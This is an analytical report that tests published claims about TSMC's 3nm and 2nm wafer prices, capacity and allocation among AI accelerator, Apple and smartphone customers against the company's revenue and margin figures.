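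The 3nm price also affects how plausible TrendForce's forecast is that 3nm capacity would pass 5/4nm capacity by the end of 2026. On the assumptions used earlier, the forecast holds for TSMC only if a 3nm wafer costs less than about 1.41 times as much as a 5nm wafer. Tom's Hardware put the 2nm price at roughly twice the 5nm price, which implies about US$15,000 for a 5nm wafer. The ratio would then be 1.3 if a 3nm wafer costs US$20,000, but 1.7 to 1.8 if it costs US$25,000–27,000. The higher ratio would count against the forecast, but the 5nm price predates the 2026 increases, so the true ratio is probably lower.

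### What the gross margin can show

Gross margin is the percentage of revenue left after production costs. TSMC reported 59.5% for the third quarter of 2025 and, according to 黃, 66.4% for the same quarter of 2026. Production costs therefore fell from 40.5% of revenue to 33.6%. If the cost of each wafer and the mix of wafers had stayed the same, prices would have had to rise by about 21% (40.5 ÷ 33.6 ≈ 1.21) to cause that drop.

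But part of the improvement came from the exchange rate. TSMC's revenue in the two currencies implies about 29.9 New Taiwan dollars to the US dollar in the first of those quarters and 32.0 in the second. If TSMC charged entirely in US dollars and paid all its costs in New Taiwan dollars, that change alone would have raised the margin by about 2.6 points. Huang also credited cost savings and higher utilisation for earlier gains. He expected the start of 2nm production to take 2–3 points off the margin for 2026, and in October he put the reduction from the overseas fabs at nearly 2 points. The rise in the margin is consistent with TrendForce's statement that TSMC raised its prices for 2026, but doesn't show how large the price increase was.

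The margin is an even weaker test of the reported 3nm price increase. TSMC (2026) reported a margin of 67.7% for the second quarter of 2026, and it fell to 66.4% in the third, when 3nm prices were supposed to rise. Huang attributed the fall mainly to 2nm. Since 3nm brings in about a third of revenue, a 15% increase on every 3nm wafer would add only about 1.5 points to the company's margin, which the costs of a new node could easily offset.

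### Estimating wafers and prices from revenue

Revenue gives a better test, because it limits which prices and wafer counts can both be right. In the third quarter of 2026, 3nm brought in 33% of wafer revenue, and TSMC's total revenue was US$46.7 billion:

33% × US$46.7 billion = US$15.4 billion for the quarter

US$15.4 billion ÷ 3 = US$5.14 billion a month

US$5.14 billion ÷ 150,000 wafers ≈ US$34,000 a wafer

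US$5.14 billion ÷ 175,000 wafers ≈ US$29,000 a wafer

These prices are upper limits, because total revenue includes income that isn't from wafers. Liberty Times also used total revenue when it put 3nm revenue for the second quarter of 2025 at NT$224 billion, 24% of TSMC's total. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that 15% of revenue comes from sources other than wafers.

| 3nm wafers shipped per month | Price from total revenue | Price after taking out 15% |
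|---|---|---|
| 150K | US$34,200 | US$29,100 |
| 160K | US$32,100 | US$27,300 |
| 175K | US$29,400 | US$25,000 |
| 180K | US$28,500 | US$24,300 |

*Average price of a 3nm wafer implied by TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.*

A price of US$20,000 doesn't fit any of the reported capacities. At that price, TSMC would have had to ship about 218,000 wafers a month, even after the 15% deduction. If it had shipped 175,000 a month, other income would have had to make up nearly a third of its revenue. Whatever 3nm cost in 2025, US$20,000 is too low as an average for the third quarter of 2026. The claim of a 50% premium is therefore out of date unless 2nm now costs far more than US$30,000.

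TSMC's 3nm revenue rose by about 28% between the second and third quarters, from US$12.1 billion to US$15.4 billion, which further narrows the range of possible prices and shipments. Even if the full 15% price increase applied to every wafer from July, shipments must have risen by at least 11%, assuming the same mix of 3nm variants. If wafers take about a quarter to get through the fab, second-quarter shipments reflect the 130,000 a month reported for early 2026, and two combinations of shipments and price fit the revenue. If shipments rose to 160,000–175,000 a month, in line with Commercial Times, the price hardly changed and was about US$25,000–27,000 after the deduction. If they rose only to 150,000, as Wedbush's estimate for the first half suggests, the average price rose by about 11%, to roughly US$29,000. The first combination matches TechNode's prices without any increase, and the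 second matches them with one.

This estimate could be wrong if a wafer takes longer than three months to make, because third-quarter sales would then reflect an earlier and smaller number of starts. Large customers may also pay less than the reported prices, and an average drawn from revenue already includes any discount they get. Changes in inventory could also affect the estimate. TSMC's inventory probably grew by about 14%, which would mean it was still making more than it sold. Inventory fell from 87 days of sales to 82 because the cost of those sales grew faster, by about a fifth.

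For 2nm, stock and time in production have a much larger effect. The node's 8% share is worth at most US$3.7 billion for the quarter, or US$1.25 billion a month. At US$30,000 a wafer, that would be about 42,000 wafers a month, or 35,000 after taking out 15%. Economic Daily News had reported 50,000 to 60,000 wafer starts a month in the first half. Dividing the monthly revenue by those numbers would give a price of only US$21,000–25,000 a wafer. Many of the wafers started by June had probably not yet been sold, so this result doesn't show that 2nm is cheap.

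Adding up sales since the start of 2nm production reduces the timing problem. 2nm brought in at most US$4.9 billion in the second and third quarters together, equivalent to about 165,000 wafers at US$30,000 each. If starts climbed steadily from 35,000 a month at the beginning of the year to 55,000 at the end of June, TSMC had started that many wafers by about the end of April. The average gap between starting a wafer and selling it would then be about five months, or longer if many of the wafers sold were started in 2025. At US$23,000 a wafer, the gap would be about four months. Either gap is plausible for a new node whose first phone chips had to be ready for autumn launches, so TSMC's revenue so far fits both the lowest and the highest reported prices for 2nm.

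## How much of the capacity goes to AI chips, Apple and other phone chips

TSMC's revenue puts an upper limit on how many 3nm wafers it could have shipped, but it doesn't show whose chips were on them. TrendForce described the customers in two press releases, from September 2024 and April 2026. Neither gives the percentage of 3nm or 2nm wafers used for AI chips.

### TrendForce's account of who uses 3nm

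In September 2024, TrendForce expected 3nm to become the main process for flagship phone and PC processors in 2025. It expected AI GPUs, custom AI chips (accelerators that a company such as Google designs for its own use) and non-flagship phone chips to stay on 5/4nm. But in April 2026, TrendForce described AI chips as moving to 3nm between late 2025 and 2026.

One way to check both statements is to look at product specifications. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers the main accelerator families and the largest phone and PC customers.

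| Chip | TSMC process | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 4nm | still outsells Rubin in 2026 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 3nm | production ramps up in 2026 |
| AMD MI350X | 3nm | already on 3nm by March 2026 |
| AMD MI400 | 2nm for compute, 3nm for supporting chips | follows the MI350X |
| Google TPU v7 | 3nm | in production during 2025 |
| Google TPU v8 | 3nm | transition begins in 2026 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 3nm | wafers enter production from early 2026 |
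| Apple A17–A19 (iPhone), M3–M5 (Mac) | 3nm | A19 and M5 in TSMC's revenue by 3Q25 |

*Processes according to Chiam and colleagues. The timing of Apple's A19 and M5 comes from TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter*.*

The 2024 forecast was right about phones and PCs. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek all put their flagship phone chips on 3nm, and Intel used it for PC processors. The forecast was also right about Nvidia, whose Blackwell GPUs stayed on 4nm. It missed Google's TPU v7, which was in production on 3nm in 2025. This was probably a small error in number of wafers, because Chiam and colleagues attribute most 3nm demand before 2026 to consumer electronics.

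The April 2026 release also fits the products, but by then much of the move had already happened or was public knowledge. SemiAnalysis had published its list seven weeks earlier. The release leaves out how much AI production remains on 4nm. Blackwell is outselling Rubin this year, so Nvidia's 3nm production is adding to its 4nm production more than replacing it. This may be one reason TSMC's 5nm revenue held steady between the first and third quarters.

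TrendForce said Nvidia was among the first to notice that capacity was tightening, and secured large volumes of 4nm and 3nm wafers early, along with packaging, memory and circuit-board materials. It said Google also had strong demand but was late in securing critical components, and that the resulting shortages held back its products. Google's early start on 3nm is consistent with this, since a company can have its wafers and still lack the parts to turn them into servers. TSMC publishes nothing about individual bookings that could confirm TrendForce's account of either company.

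Later reporting suggests that the allocation was still shifting. In September 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cited supply-chain sources who said that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity, but that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, had obtained more 3nm wafers.

### SemiAnalysis's estimate of AI's share

In the best-known estimate, Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put AI's share of TSMC's 3nm output at just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their count includes the processors that run alongside accelerators in AI servers and the networking chips that connect them. Nvidia's Rubin systems, for example, also use 3nm for the Vera CPU and the NVLink 6 switch. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* describes the 86% too narrowly, as the share going to "AI accelerators".

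The report also estimates that smartphone chips will use 437,000 3nm wafers in 2026. The press figures imply roughly 1.8 million wafer starts for the year. Phones would take about 24% of those and AI about 60%, or a little over a million wafers, leaving roughly 16% for PC processors and everything else. That split is believable, so SemiAnalysis's shares are at least compatible with the Taiwanese newspapers' capacity figures.

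The 2027 figure implies much less 3nm capacity for customers outside AI. If capacity rises from 180,000 to 210,000 wafers a month during the year, the fabs could start about 2.3 million wafers. An 86% share would give AI about 2 million, nearly twice as many as in 2026. All other customers together would get about 330,000, less than half of this year's 720,000. Chiam and colleagues expect part of that drop to come from phone makers' planned move to 2nm, but they think the 3nm shortage is hastening the move. Customers who can't get enough 3nm wafers may have to sell old products for longer or skip ahead to 2nm.

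They give several reasons why TSMC favours AI customers. Accelerators are larger and need more complex packaging, so they bring in more money per chip. AI has also driven most of TSMC's growth, and the big AI companies' commitments let TSMC see demand several years ahead, while the phone and PC markets are close to saturated. On TSMC's July 2026 call, Wei described a less one-sided process in which the company works with customers to balance the supply of CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators, but he declined to give numbers.

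### Whether weak phone demand frees wafers for AI

TSMC can't add 3nm capacity quickly, so for now one customer can get more wafers only if another takes fewer. Chiam and colleagues think phone makers are the most likely to give some up. As of March 2026, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek had ordered wafers expecting phone sales to grow slightly. But rising memory prices were making phones more expensive, and SemiAnalysis saw signs that forecasts would change to a decline of more than 10%. The phone companies would then cut their orders, and TSMC could offer those wafers to AI customers.

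The report calculates that moving 5% of the phone wafers, about 22,000, to AI chips would allow about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs or 300,000 more TPU v7 chips. Moving 25%, about 109,000 wafers, would allow about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPUs.

These numbers hold only if the other parts are available. Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which TSMC joins to the processor with a packaging method called CoWoS. Chiam and colleagues acknowledge the memory shortage but think packaging is becoming less of a problem. In April, however, TrendForce expected the severe shortage of this type of packaging to ease only slightly by 2027. Wei said in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, which supports TrendForce's view. Some of the wafers that phone makers give up might therefore not become finished accelerators for a while.

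TSMC's revenue by product type gives some evidence on whether phone demand weakened. The company groups accelerators with PC and server processors and networking chips in its HPC category.

| Quarter | HPC share | Smartphone share | HPC revenue | Smartphone revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3Q25 | 57% | 30% | US$18.9bn | US$9.9bn |
| 4Q25 | 55% | 32% | US$18.5bn | US$10.8bn |
| 2Q26 | 66% | 22% | US$26.5bn | US$8.8bn |
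| 3Q26 | 68% | 21% | US$31.8bn | US$9.8bn |

*TSMC's revenue from HPC and smartphones. The shares come from TSMC, TSMC, TSMC and 黃, in order of quarter. The dollar figures are the shares multiplied by total revenue.*

HPC revenue grew by about 68% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, while smartphone revenue hardly changed. HPC accounted for about 95% of TSMC's growth over the year. Since TSMC raised its prices for 2026 and some phone chips moved to more expensive 2nm wafers, flat revenue probably means phone companies bought fewer advanced wafers. This fits SemiAnalysis's argument, and Wei also said in July that rising component prices were hurting consumer markets. The revenue figures don't show how many wafers went from phone companies to AI customers, because AI customers also got wafers from new capacity.

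### The first customers for 2nm

Phone chip designers have a larger role at 2nm. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Tight Amid Mobile, HPC Demand*, which relays a Commercial Times report, lists Apple and Qualcomm as the main 2nm customers in 2026. The newspaper expected AMD to start producing 2nm CPUs the same year, followed by Google in the third quarter of 2027 and Amazon in the fourth. Nvidia would wait until 2028 and use A16 for its Feynman GPU.

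The article also cites a Wccftech report that Apple had secured more than half of the first 2nm capacity. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026), another SemiAnalysis report, puts Apple's share at 48%, but that figure covers 2nm and A16 together. SemiAnalysis expects phone makers to skip A16, which TSMC designed mainly for HPC. Apple could easily take more than half of the wafers at the start and less than half once the AI customers arrive. By SemiAnalysis's count, Apple has taken over half of the launch capacity of every node since 20nm, so a large early share would be normal.

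The sources disagree about when AI chips will reach 2nm in large numbers. Commercial Times listed Google's eighth-generation TPU among the chips that would ramp up on 2nm from 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects it to stay on 3nm. If SemiAnalysis is right, Google will compete for 3nm wafers for longer, and phone chips will probably keep a larger share of 2nm in 2027.

### AI accelerators in TSMC's revenue

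About once a year, TSMC reports the approximate share of its revenue that comes from AI accelerators. On Energy's *TSMC's AI Accelerator Revenue Set to Skyrocket* quotes the definition TSMC gave with its 2024 results, which covers AI GPUs, custom AI chips and controllers for high-bandwidth memory, all for training and inference in data centres. These products brought in "close to mid-teens percent" of revenue in 2024. TSMC put the 2025 share in the "high-teens", which would be roughly US$21–23 billion. If the 2024 share was 14%, accelerator revenue grew by 65–85% in 2025, less than the doubling TSMC had forecast.

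This definition excludes server CPUs and network switches, both of which SemiAnalysis counts as AI. The difference is becoming more important. Wei said in July that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, were increasing the need for CPUs in AI data centres. The accelerator figure also can't be compared directly with 3nm revenue, because it covers all nodes and in 2025 probably came mostly from 4nm chips such as Blackwell.

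TSMC hasn't given a share for 2026. In January it forecast that revenue from accelerators would grow by an average of mid-to-high fifties percent a year between 2024 and 2029, against about 25% for the whole company. At those rates, accelerators would rise from 14% of revenue in 2024 to 41–47% in 2029. In July Wei refused to update the growth rate, but said it was "stronger than what we said before".

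The change in HPC revenue suggests accelerators may already be close to the 2029 level. If they made up 18% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and then accounted for all of HPC's growth, their share would have reached about 40% a year later. The true figure is probably lower, because sales of server CPUs and networking chips must have grown too.

### Nvidia's and Apple's shares of revenue

TSMC's annual report lists the customers that provide at least 10% of its revenue but doesn't name them. Customer A provided 19% of revenue in 2025, up from 12% in 2024, and Customer B provided 17%, down from 22%. Customer A's spending more than doubled to NT$727 billion, while Customer B's rose by 3% to NT$645 billion.

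Customer A is almost certainly Nvidia and Customer B Apple. On the SemiWiki forum, user nl (2026) quoted a Taiwan News report that based this identification on Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's remark that his company had become TSMC's largest customer. Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom* also named Nvidia. This fits an earlier reading by the newsletter TechSoda, which took the 22% customer of 2024 to be Apple and the 12% customer to be Nvidia. When Culpium asked about the ranking for *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage*, TSMC's Wendell Huang replied, "We don't discuss that."

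In January 2026, Kundojjala and colleagues estimated that Apple had spent US$24 billion at TSMC in 2025, 20% of TSMC's revenue, and was still its largest customer. If Customer B in the annual report is Apple, Apple spent about US$20.7 billion, or 17% of revenue, so the estimate was about 16% too high. SemiAnalysis's estimates of 3nm wafers could easily be wrong by as much, since they also depend on a guess about how each customer's spending divides among nodes.

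Its forecasts also seem to have changed quickly. The January report forecast that Nvidia would use more 3nm wafers than Apple by the fourth quarter of 2027. Two months later, Chiam and colleagues put AI at 86% of 3nm for the whole of 2027, which would leave Apple at most 14%. Nvidia would presumably pass that share well before the end of the year.

Nvidia's share of revenue can't be used as a measure of AI's share either. Its 19% is at the top of the range that "high-teens" could mean for accelerators, yet TSMC's accelerator figure also includes chips for AMD, Google and Amazon. A good part of what Nvidia bought must therefore fall outside TSMC's definition. That part probably includes gaming GPUs, CPUs and networking chips, and it may include packaging if TSMC doesn't count that as accelerator revenue. Apple's 17% also covers more than phone chips, because Kundojjala and colleagues point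 out that TSMC counts Apple's Mac and iPad chips as HPC.

### What the figures imply about 3nm

The split between HPC and other products is by itself compatible with almost any AI share of 3nm. In the third quarter of 2026, HPC made up 68% of TSMC's revenue and other products 32%, while 3nm made up 33% of wafer revenue. In principle, HPC could have filled all of the 3nm capacity, or phones, cars and household devices could have filled nearly all of it.

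Knowing which products use which node narrows this range. Car chips and connected devices are unlikely to use much 3nm, and TSMC only finished qualifying its 3nm process for cars in 2025. That leaves smartphones, at 21% of revenue. Phone chips should also make up most of the first 2nm production, which was 8% of wafer revenue. If all of the 2nm revenue came from phones, they had at most 13 percentage points left for 3nm, so HPC's minimum share of 3nm was:

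(33 − 13) ÷ 33 ≈ 61%

However, the product shares are percentages of total revenue, while the node shares are percentages of wafer revenue alone. Applying the 15% deduction used in the price estimates lowers HPC's minimum share of 3nm revenue to about 49%. The minimum would also fall by roughly three points for each point of 2nm revenue that came from AMD's processors instead of phones. But many phone chips still use 5/4nm and older nodes, which leaves less phone revenue for 3nm and pushes HPC's actual share above the minimum.

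The same calculation gives a minimum of zero for the third and fourth quarters of 2025, when smartphone revenue was large enough to account for all 3nm revenue, and a minimum of 24–37% for the second quarter of 2026. The timing of this rise agrees with TrendForce's account of AI chips arriving on 3nm between late 2025 and 2026, though a higher minimum doesn't prove that the actual share rose.

Some of this HPC production is for PCs. Kundojjala and colleagues estimated Apple's spending on Mac and iPad processors at US$4.9 billion in 2025, or about US$1.2 billion a quarter. At that rate, these processors would account for 8–9% of 3nm revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Excluding them leaves at least 40–53% for AI chips, Intel's PC processors and ordinary server chips.

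SemiAnalysis's estimate of just under 60% for AI in 2026 is therefore plausible, but TSMC's figures are also consistent with an AI share of 45% or 75%. Nothing TSMC publishes shows how many 3nm wafers still go to phones and PCs, so its figures set no useful upper limit. AI's share of wafers may be somewhat lower than its share of revenue if, as Chiam and colleagues suggest, TSMC earns more from AI chips than from phone chips.
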